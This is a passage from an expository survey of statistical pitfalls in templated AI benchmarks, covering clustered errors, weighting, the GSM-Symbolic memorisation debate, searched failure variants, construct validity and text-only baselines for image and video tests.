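Every test had 100 questions, and the simple intervals were about equally wide in all four designs. With ten templates, though, they missed the true value half the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, made the intervals much more reliable, but with only ten templates they still missed too often.

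Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot test or the published results of earlier models, and multiplying the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. A pilot on 15 of the original questions behind the templates gave a ρ of 0.74. For ten templates with ten instances each, the factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, which raises the simple standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured spread of 9.2. With a correlation this high, going from five to ten instances per template narrows the spread by only about 2 percent.

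The value of 0.74 comes from one small model and may not apply to others. Qiu also averaged 16 attempts at each question, which raises ρ by removing much of the luck in single answers, so a benchmark that asks each question once would probably have a lower ρ. DiagnosticIQ's ρ seems to be higher than 0.74, since De Silva and colleagues put the effective sample size of its 6,690 questions at about 130, barely more than the number of rules. For a score near 74 percent, that gives a margin of error of about 7.6 points in either direction, compared with 1.1 if the questions were unrelated.

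At the other extreme, the correlation between tasks from the same project was only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Such tasks have much less in common than two instances of the same template. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the spread from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Templates can also resemble one another. FinChain has five for each topic, and a model that misunderstands bond pricing may fail all five. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from only 100 original questions, so Qiu had to keep all versions of a question together when splitting the pilot data from the test data. When templates are related like this, the design effect calculated from them is still too small, and it is safer to group by topic or original question. Outside templated tests, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025)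 found similar groups of related questions in widely used benchmarks. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the original GSM-Symbolic comparison with mixed models, which suit grouped data.

### Comparing two models

The difference between two models' scores is often less uncertain when both models answer the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of these differences. If both models fail the same hard templates, the failures cancel out. The relevant ρ is then the correlation between differences within a template.

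This correlation can be tiny and still matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated it for nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation was 0.001, giving a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5, because the gap between those models came mainly from particular subjects. On DiagnosticIQ, the three best models scored within one point of each other, and statistical tests that treated each rule as a group could not distinguish them.

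### These templates or the whole domain

Whether more instances help depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards agency, points out in its announcement of the paper, *New Report*, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

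Templates add a level in between, which is accuracy on everything that the existing templates can generate. The variance of the average score has a part for each of the two wider questions:

variance = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

The first part of the variance comes from the choice of templates and the second from the choice of instances. For 100 templates with 50 instances each, the two parts are 0.00048 and 0.0000224. Only the second part matters for a score on these 100 templates alone, so the standard error is √0.0000224, or 0.47 points, and doubling the instances lowers it to 0.33. An estimate for the whole domain includes both parts, and doubling the instances lowers its standard error only from 2.24 to 2.22 points.

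Even the wider interval applies to the whole domain only if the questions, or the groups they come in, are random draws from a large unseen population, as Miller's framework assumes. But experts choose the templates rather than drawing them at random, and they pick tasks that they know, that matter to them and that a program can answer. Circuit analysis, for example, had no chance of being included in EngTrace.

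A benchmark has no results for task types without a template, so no formula can estimate how a model would do on them. Suppose the templates cover 80 percent of a field's calculations, and a model gets 80 percent of those right but only 40 percent of the rest. Its accuracy across the field is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 percent, which is below the interval of 75.6 to 84.4. More templates of the same kinds would narrow the interval, but it would still center on about 80 percent rather than 72. Qiu met the same problem when drawing 40 tasks from a single SWE-bench project. Nine of the 12 projects had too few tasks to be eligible, so no weighting of the sample could give an unbiased estimate for all 500 tasks.

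### Weighting

A plain average gives more weight to templates with more instances. In ZephyrusBench, for example, 19 hand-made task types supply 1,740 of the 2,230 instances. Varambally and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini as an agent that could query the weather data, and also without the data as a blind baseline.

| GPT-5 mini | With data | Without data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made types | 60.4% | 8.6% | 51.8 points |
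| Semi-automatic types | 64.1% | 46.9% | 17.2 points |
| All, weighted by instances | 61.2% | 17.0% | 44.2 points |
| All, weighted by number of types | 62.7% | 32.0% | 30.6 points |

The last row weights each group's average by its number of types, but within a group, types with more questions still count for more. Even this rough correction shrinks the advantage of having the data from 44 to 31 points, with the same model answers. It raises the weight of the semi-automatic types from 22 to 61 percent, and these include many yes-or-no questions, which a model can often get right by guessing.

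Weighting can also reverse a ranking. Without the data, Qwen3-30B scored 16.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15.7 percent when every instance counted equally. When the scores were weighted by number of types, Gemini led 29.0 percent to 25.3 percent.

Weighting all types equally also has a drawback, because 59 percent of the total would then depend on noisy scores. These scores come from 29 of the semi-automatic types, which share 290 instances, about ten each, so a single answer can change a type's score by around ten points. EngTrace avoids having to choose a weighting by drawing 15 instances from every template.

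Neither average necessarily reflects how often the tasks come up at work. In DiagnosticIQ, 58 percent of the questions concern air handling units, the machines that circulate air in large buildings. De Silva and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose, because these units are the most common equipment at most sites. They also report a score that balances rules and types of equipment. Publishing both scores is sensible, since a maintenance firm may want the unbalanced one and a researcher interested in breadth may want the balanced one.

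### Where more instances do help

With many instances per template, researchers can measure how reliably a model solves each kind of problem. A model that solves all 15 instances of a template might still fail up to 18 percent of the time, since a model with that failure rate would get 15 in a row right about one time in twenty. Fifty correct answers in a row lower this limit to about 6 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300. A company that wants to use a model for one particular calculation can't substitute an average over many templates for such a test.

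If a test set leaks, its makers can also generate another from the same templates without paying experts again. The new questions should be about as difficult as the old ones, but they differ only in their slot values, and the wording and method of each problem stay the same.

More questions also help with training, because a model can learn from thousands of variations that would add little to a test's precision. De Silva and colleagues trained models on questions from their benchmark and found that models already trained to reason did better when they learned from example answers, while the others did better with reinforcement learning. Developers who train a model on questions from one template need to test it on different templates, because a test that changes only the numbers can't show whether the model has learned more than that one kind of problem.

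## What changing the numbers reveals

A model that solves a question but fails it with different numbers appears to have memorised the answer. Test questions often end up in training data, which researchers call contamination, and changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong.

A drop in accuracy on fresh variants suggests memorisation, or reasoning that fails after small changes, only if the variants require the same reasoning as the original questions, are equally hard, and have only one sensible reading. The drop must also be too large to be due to chance. Researchers have disputed each of these conditions since 2024.

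### Three ways to score the variants

Suppose a model answers five variants of each of four finance templates.

| Template | Variants solved |
|---|---|
| Compound interest | 5 of 5 |
| Taxes paid | 5 of 5 |
| Bond price | 4 of 5 |
| Loan repayment | 2 of 5 |

The model's average accuracy is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Its all-variants accuracy, the share of templates on which it solved every variant, is two out of four, or 50 percent. Worst-case accuracy is the share of templates that it solves for every permitted filling. Researchers usually can't measure this exactly, since the tax template alone allows 23,526 sets of numbers for each company. But if someone finds one set that the model gets wrong, the tax template no longer counts as solved, and worst-case accuracy is at most one out of four, or 25 percent.

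All-variants accuracy depends on how many variants there are. A model with a 95 percent chance of solving each variant, independently of the others, will solve all of them 77 percent of the time if there are five and only 8 percent of the time if there are 50. Two all-variants scores are therefore comparable only if both tests used the same number of variants.

### The "reasoning gap"

Srivastava and colleagues rewrote the MATH test by generating three new versions of each question, and gave a model credit only if it solved the original and all three new versions. GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 originals but only 541 in all four versions, a fall of 58.35 percent. They called this percentage the reasoning gap, with 0 meaning true reasoning and 100 meaning full memorisation. The other models they tested had gaps of up to 80.31 percent.

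This measure compares success on one version of a question with success on all four. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 75 percent chance of solving any version of any question would score 75 percent on the originals and 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, on all four versions together. That relative gap of 58 percent is almost exactly GPT-4's.

However, random slips can't be the main explanation. The imaginary model would have a gap of 25 percent with one new version, 44 percent with two and 58 percent with three. The real gaps were close to their final size with just one new version. Once the numbers changed, the models failed most of the lost questions consistently. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would new versions that are harder than the originals.

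Some of the new versions were much harder than the originals. One original question asks for the probability that two spinners, one labelled 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the other 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, give a product that is a two-digit even number. GPT-4 correctly answered 7/20 but replied "NO SOLUTION" to all three new versions, and Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its original success had been spurious. Yet the code they print for this question can put five-digit labels on the spinners and ask about ten-digit products, with at least 20 products to check. It can also add labels to the first spinner while the text still describes four sections, which makes "no solution" a reasonable reply. The researchers also used a simple prompt that did not ask for step-by-step working, and they expected better prompting to shrink the gap.

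### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues made a fairer comparison later in 2024. They arranged their 5,000 grade-school questions into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template, and compared a model's average score on these sets with its score on the 100 originals. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question. In other experiments, they added either conditions that make a problem longer or a clause that should make no difference to the answer.

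| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers lowered the scores of 22 of the 25 models, though often only by a few points. Scores also varied between sets, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as signs that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

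Lower scores on problems with added conditions are weak evidence for this, because the conditions also change the reasoning. One original problem is about a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of 6 + 25 = 31 dollars. In the longest version, the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and any bill above $10 gets a 25 percent discount. The solver now has to add 6, 7.50 and 10.50 to get 24 dollars, then notice that the discount applies and reduce the bill to 18 dollars. Any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on the longer problem, whether or not it has memorised the shorter one.

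### Whether the drop is larger than chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether scores on the 50 sets of variants differed from the original score, which they treated as exact even though it comes from only 100 questions, each asked once. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, allowed for uncertainty in both the original and variant scores. It found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

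The results for two of those four models are doubtful. They are Gemma-7b, one of the three that did worse, and Llama3-8b, the one that did better. In the table the critique relied on, each has exactly the same average and spread on the variants as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the originals are 13 to 17 points apart. The most likely explanation is that someone copied one version's results into the other's row.

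*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) avoids this problem because its researchers reran 20 of the open models. Their analysis gives each template its own level of difficulty, so it compares each original with its own variants. Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. That count is not corrected for running 20 tests, about one of which would be expected to look significant by chance.

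A score of 88 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a real loss of four or five points in a single model could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Testing many models together should help, and the ICLR critique found weak evidence of a general decline across seven models, each from a different family. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be easier than their variants, every model will do worse on the variants, and adding more models can't separate this effect from memorisation.

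Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a grade-school problem will solve it every time, so a model that solved the original should also solve every version in which only the names are different. Gemma2-9b failed some of these versions. This is a good argument against treating the model as a perfect reasoner, and harder numbers can't explain the failures because the numbers were the same. But the failures are poor evidence of memorised answers, because a memorised answer would still be correct after a change of names, and average scores on the renamed questions were close to those on the originals.

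### Whether the variants are equally hard

Mirzadeh and colleagues introduce their templates with a question about 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The answer is the number of bouncy balls, 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14. In the template, the total runs from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, as ICLR Blogposts pointed out. The template therefore can't produce the original question, and the total and answer are larger in every variant.

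To estimate the effect, the critique measured how often two small models add numbers of various lengths correctly, then calculated their chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, that chance was 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ranges that include the original values. The 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's total drop of 5.9 points on the benchmark. For Llama-3-8B, the difference was less than one point. These estimates cover only one template, so they are weak evidence about the other 99.

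*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* covers all 100. It measures the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so the total rises by one when a number is multiplied by ten. For the original toy problem, the sum is log 62 + log 31 + log 8 + log 9 = 5.1. For a variant with 300 toys, including 50 blocks, 40 animals and 60 rings, it is 7.6. Across the benchmark, the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, and the share of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two.

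Once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt, and in some versions the model wrote a short Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote programs, which suggests that it had mostly set up the problems correctly but made arithmetic errors.

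Larger numbers can't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9 percent were correct on the full original test and 98.3 percent on the variants. If a solution takes four calculations and any mistake spoils it, this difference would lower accuracy by about two points, from 95.7 to 93.4 percent, but the model's accuracy fell by eight points. For the base version of the same model and for Mathstral-7B, the newer analysis also found no explanation except patterns learned in training. But their drops disappeared when the worked examples were worded differently, so both models may simply have been very sensitive to the format of the prompt.

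### Whether the question has only one reading

The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant clauses to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Most of the models in that experiment did no better when shown eight solved variants of the same question, none with such a clause.

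Scores dropped significantly for all 25 models in the ICLR critique, so chance can't explain these results. But people rarely mention that some kiwis are small without a reason, so a reader may assume the small ones shouldn't be counted.

Other researchers tested this idea in March 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which gave them 945 usable questions. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions (12 percent) passed. The models lost between zero and two points on those 117, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

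With 117 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus four points, so a small effect could go undetected, but not a 30-point drop like GPT-4o's in 2024. The choice of questions is a bigger concern. A second auditor, Opus 4.6, kept 36 percent of the questions, and the two auditors agreed only modestly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared with either auditor's selection. However, a language model may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that another model gets it wrong. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a clause about an item's sale price last month, although a careful reader would use the current price. The filter may therefore have removed some fair but difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones.

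One of the 2024 failures was plainly a mistake. Liam buys school supplies at stated current prices, and the question is how much he should pay now, assuming prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10 percent off every price and answered $261.90.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) provides a second check. Golsefid generated 4,473 altered questions from the same 100 problems, some by adding increasing numbers of irrelevant sentences. Language models checked that the added sentences left the problem unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the added context well, but GPT-4o mini fell below 80 percent of its normal accuracy. Irrelevant text can therefore mislead a weaker model even after a check for ambiguity, so the audited replication probably doesn't show that ambiguity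 was the whole problem in 2024. All four models in the study, none of them a leading model of 2026, often failed when the added text contained instructions that conflicted with the task.

### Searching for variants that fail

Random variants of a template may miss the values that cause models to fail. Mondorf and colleagues therefore searched for such values, using 100 templates from each of GSM-Symbolic, FinChain and EngTrace.

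Their search uses the model's internal activations to recognise a difficult variant. They collect up to 200 responses in which the model solved other variants of the same template, and average the activations over each response. A new variant counts as difficult if the activations during its response are far from those of the successful responses. The measure, called the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account how widely the successful responses' activations spread in each direction. With a single activation, it would be (x − μ)²/σ², where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation among the successful responses. If those responses averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an activation of 16 would score (16 − 10)²/2² = 9.

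The search then goes through the following steps:

1. Start from one variant and change its slots one at a time to produce neighbouring variants, adding some random ones.
2. Rank them with a quick estimate that uses only the text of the question.
3. Choose 16 candidates, most of them from the top of the ranking and the rest at random, and have the model answer them.
4. Calculate the distance for each response and keep the 16 variants with the largest distances.
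5. Repeat this from each of the 16 for a total of 15 rounds, which examines up to 3,840 variants per template.

For a fair comparison, Mondorf and colleagues also drew an equal number of variants at random.

| Model and benchmark | Measure | Random variants | Searched variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM-Symbolic | Drop from originals | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, GSM-Symbolic | Drop from originals | 2.2% | 9.0% |
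| Qwen-2.5-72B, FinChain | Error rate | 11.9% | 20.1% |

The drops were up to five times as large as with random variants. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust model on GSM-Symbolic, with a drop of only 2.3 percent across all the variants in its search, but it solved only 42 percent of the hardest twentieth. FinChain and EngTrace have no original questions to compare with, so they report error rates instead.

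This is the strongest evidence that a good average can hide failures on problems with the same solution. The random and searched variants come from the same templates and ranges, so ranges that exclude the original values can't explain the difference between them. The search also decides whether to keep a candidate without using its reference answer.

The search doesn't show why the models fail, though. The distance depends on the response itself, and a response that has gone wrong tends to be far from the successful ones. The search therefore partly detects mistakes, rather than measuring how hard the question would be for another solver. It may also favour awkward numbers within the permitted ranges. Mondorf and colleagues observed that variants with medium distances typically led to small arithmetic errors, while those with large distances often caused the whole solution to break down.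 Arithmetic slips with awkward numbers are a failure of robustness, but they have little to do with memorised test questions.

The error rate on inputs found by deliberately searching for failures is also not a measure of how often users will encounter errors. An accountant whose figures vary more or less at random needs the average error rate. The worst case matters more when a rare failure would be very harmful or when someone could choose inputs to cause one.

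All seven models in this study were open models released in 2024, so the size of the drops may not apply to current models. Newer models do much better on random variants, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results on EngTrace show. But 15 random instances per template are a much weaker test than a search through up to 3,840 variants.

The search would need changes to run on the leading closed models, because their developers don't give outsiders access to the internal activations. Mondorf and colleagues also tried a simpler distance, which counts the words, numbers and symbols that must change to turn a response into the most similar successful one. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response had a larger distance than a correct one in 78 percent of pairs, compared with 80 percent for the activation-based distance. The simpler distance needs only the text of the responses, so researchers could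 combine it with random candidates to test any model.

### Memorised answers and learned templates

Changing the numbers in a question prevents a model from relying on a memorised answer, but the model can still apply a memorised method. A model trained on thousands of tax questions from one template may have learned to subtract the change in the balance (closing minus opening) from the expense whenever the template's wording appears. It will then solve every variant with new numbers, but may still fail if the question gives the cash paid and asks for the expense.

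| What the model has learned | Original question | Same template, new numbers | New template, same principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Solves | Fails | Fails |
| The template's procedure | Solves | Solves | Often fails |
| The accounting principle | Solves | Solves | Solves |

Only new templates can distinguish the last two rows.

Researchers studied this kind of overlap before the GSM-Symbolic debate. Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023) sorted the questions in *FERMAT*, a test of arithmetic in word problems, by how much they shared with a model's training examples. For a test question that requires 5 × (2 + 3), the overlap is exact if the training examples include (3 + 2) × 5. If they include (5 − 2) ÷ 3, the model has seen all the numbers but with other operations. If they include only 4 + 7, it has seen one of the operations but none of the numbers. A new variant of a familiar template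 resembles this last case, with new numbers and familiar operations, except that the wording is also familiar.

Sivakumar and Moosavi also built training questions from templates. Two secondary-school mathematics teachers wrote 100 of the templates and a third reviewed them, and the researchers took another 226 from existing collections to add variety. They report that more diverse templates substantially improved performance. The models were small by today's standards, but the finding fits the idea that a model learns something from a new template that it can't learn from new numbers in an old one.

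Two later training experiments support the same conclusion. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on variants of GSM-Symbolic questions that it had got wrong. Its accuracy on other variants rose from 69 percent to as much as 88 percent. The training questions come from the same 99 templates as the test set, which has ten variants of each, although they describe the data as split by template. This design suits their aim of making the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it can't show whether the model became better at other problems.

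Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added condition, generated from 50 templates that were not in the test. The model improved only slightly on test questions with one added condition and got worse on those with two. The two experiments used different models and training, so the size of the difference between their results is only a rough guide.

The same issue affects MedCalc-Bench, whose training and test sets use the same 55 calculators. When Ye and colleagues trained a small model on its questions, accuracy rose even with faulty reference answers. The test notes describe different patients, so the model could not just repeat answers, but it had practised every formula and scoring rule in the test. This overlap would not matter to a hospital that needs exactly these calculators. To test whether the model can apply an unfamiliar medical rule, researchers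 would have to train it on, say, 45 calculators and test it on the other ten.

Outsiders seldom know what commercial models were trained on, and the templates are often easy to get. Mondorf and colleagues downloaded the GSM-Symbolic, FinChain and EngTrace templates from public websites. A developer could do the same and generate any number of practice questions. EngTrace's private seed hides the exact test questions, but not the wording or solution methods of templates that are already public.

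Srivastava and colleagues kept their code secret and planned to publish three new sets of questions every quarter. This makes it harder to prepare a model for the test, but anyone who compares several versions of a question can see which parts change and reconstruct much of the template. A more dependable safeguard is to hold back some templates and compare a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on public templates of similar difficulty. If experts write all the templates together and divide them at random into the two groups, a clearly higher score on the public group is good evidence that the model has learned those templates.

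## Whether a correct answer shows the intended skill

Testing a model on new templates can show that it has learned more than one procedure, but not which skill it used. A model may answer a question about a satellite image correctly without using the image. It may also read a patient's record without error and still answer incorrectly because it does not recall a constant in a formula.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A model's score is too high if it can answer questions without the intended skill, and too low if it has the skill but fails because it lacks something irrelevant. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists faulty questions, accidental correlations and unintended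 shortcuts among the causes of these errors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a similar problem in trials of AI assistance, where AI can raise people's scores by making their answers longer or more fluent without improving their skills.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark makers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. Then 29 experts read those, accepted 445, and answered 21 questions about each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

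Most papers (78.2 percent) defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of these definitions were of contested concepts. In 61.2 percent of the papers, the ability combined several others, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. Only 35.2 percent of the papers compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

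Some of these judgements are subjective. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and it ends before FinChain, EngTrace and ZephyrusBench appeared.

Its advice still applies to them. In GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test, a model can reason correctly but get the answer wrong because of an arithmetic slip. Bean and colleagues suggest that models could answer with an expression, which the grader would evaluate. For the tax template, a model would write 30,000 − (9,000 − 6,000).

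Comparing model rankings is another way to test what benchmarks measure. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two benchmarks of different abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the 17 capability benchmarks, those with different labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", often agreed as closely as those with the same label. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

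These results don't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same ability. The labels are broad, and the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so all the rankings look alike. But if a finance benchmark ranks models exactly as a general mathematics test does, its scores are weak evidence of a separate financial skill.

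### How templates make answers guessable

The ranges of a template's slots limit its answers, and a solver who has seen enough instances can exploit those limits. In the tax template with the ranges that Mondorf and colleagues used, the tax debt grows by 0 to 11,000 dollars, most often by 3,000 to 6,000. A solver could ignore both balances and always subtract 4,500 from the expense. For an expense of 30,000 and a debt that rises from 6,000 to 11,000, this gives 25,500. The correct answer is 25,000, so the guess passes under FinChain's 5 percent rule. This method passes for 43 percent of the 23,526 permitted sets of numbers under that rule and for 9 percent under a 1 percent rule.

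Guessing gives a capable model little advantage here, because the subtraction is easy. It helps more when the intended method is hard, such as counting objects in a video or searching through forty years of weather data.

The way a program computes its answers can also create patterns in them. If a template asks whether a temperature exceeds a threshold drawn from a wide range, the answer may nearly always be "no" for high thresholds and "yes" for low ones. EHRSQL's filter likewise rules out "no matching records" as an answer.

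### Satellite images and map data

Some of the clearest evidence comes from questions about satellite images. In *RSVQA*, Lobry, Marcos and colleagues (2020) generated such questions from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. Their program chose a type of object, such as a road or a residential building, sometimes added a size, shape or position, and put the description into a template. It then found the answer by counting or measuring the matching objects on the map. This produced 77,232 questions about 772 satellite images of the Netherlands and more than a million about aerial images of the north-eastern United States.

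The researchers trained a model on each collection and tested it twice, once with the right images and once with a randomly chosen image for each question.

| Test images | Right image | Random image | Improvement over random image, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 79.1% | 73.8% | 20% |
| New York area | 83.2% | 73.8% | 36% |
| Philadelphia | 78.2% | 72.5% | 21% |

The last column uses a formula from Chappuis, Walt and colleagues (2023), in *The curse of language biases in remote sensing VQA*:

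improvement = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the accuracy a model can reach without the right image. For the Netherlands, it was 73.8 percent. The right image raised accuracy to about 79 percent, a gain of 5.3 points, which is only 20 percent of the 26.2 points it could have added.

"Yes" and "no" were almost equally common in the Dutch collection, at 34.9 and 34.3 percent of all answers. Even with that balance, a model can guess well if the answers depend on the type of object. Suppose the answer is "yes" for nine of ten questions about roads but only one of ten about round religious buildings. Half of all the answers are "yes", but a model that uses only the type of object can get 18 out of 20 right.

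Chappuis and colleagues tested for such patterns by training models without images, replacing images with black, white or random ones, and analysing how often each answer occurred. They found that the bias was worse than in similar tests on ordinary photographs, which they attribute partly to the simple templates and partly to how alike places in one region look. This likeness also affects the random-image test, because a random Dutch image may well contain roads, fields and houses and so can support the correct answer by accident. The 73.8 percent therefore doesn't come from the wording alone.

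A model can only guess the answers to some questions in the Dutch collection, because many small houses and roads are invisible at a resolution of 10 metres, although the map includes them. *Overcoming Language Bias in Remote Sensing Visual Question Answering via Adversarial Training* (Yuan, Mou and Zhu, 2023) tried to reduce guessing by changing how models learn. It also proposed a metric that combines a model's accuracy with how much that accuracy drops when the image is random.

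Later language models can guess answers without any training on the collection. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs*, tested models on the reasoning questions of XLRS-Bench, an earlier satellite benchmark. Qwen3-8B, a small text-only model, got 51.6 percent right, while GPT-4o got 45.2 percent with the images. A score of 45 or even 50 percent on these questions is therefore no evidence that a model can see anything in the images. The comparison doesn't show that images make a model worse, because the two models are different.

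For their own benchmark, Dang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B attempt the questions without images, then removed or rewrote any the models could answer from the text. They report that the gap between text-only models and models given images is wider on the new benchmark. But the text-only models in that comparison are the two they used for filtering, so these models were almost certain to score low. A stronger text-only model might still find clues in the text.

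### Training on the test set

A blind baseline, obtained without the image, data or document, shows what a model can already guess, but not what it could learn to guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stricter check that benchmark makers can run before release:

1. Remove the images or videos, and divide the test questions into five groups, or folds.
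2. Train a text-only model, in this case Qwen2-7B, on the questions and reference answers of four folds.
3. Test it on the fifth fold.
4. Repeat this until each fold has served once as the test.

Every question then has a score from a model that never trained on that question. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the answer is. The average score indicates how much of the benchmark a model can answer from text patterns, and the individual scores indicate which questions are easiest to guess. Comparing these scores with the same model's scores before training shows how much of its performance came from training on the test set.

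| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor spaces, video) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (objects in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the two benchmarks with the largest gains, both use templates. Before training, the model's scores on MMStar and VSI-Bench were almost the same, so an ordinary blind test would not have distinguished them. On MMMU, training didn't help Qwen2-7B, but GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without images, which suggests that it relied on general knowledge.

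VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how long a piece of furniture is. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Dishwashers average 90.4 centimetres along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a model can estimate their size without watching the video. Ceiling lights average 71.8 centimetres with a standard deviation of 55.8, so their size is much harder to guess. In CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, and bookcases were never the closer object in the 42 that mention them.

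VSI-Bench has several questions about each scene. If a training question reveals the order in which objects appear in a video, the model can use that order to answer a test question about the same video. This leak between folds exaggerates how much a model could learn about other scenes. Keeping all questions about one scene in the same fold prevents this leak. Brown and colleagues did this with a second, simpler program that predicts answers from features such as an object's average size. Its score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of questions about order of appearance. The gain from training the language model fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of that gain came from patterns that hold across scenes.

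A model can pick up these patterns without seeing the test questions. The researchers used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other scenes and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without them (from 25.9 to 44.7). The gain with the videos therefore doesn't by itself show that the model became much better at understanding space.

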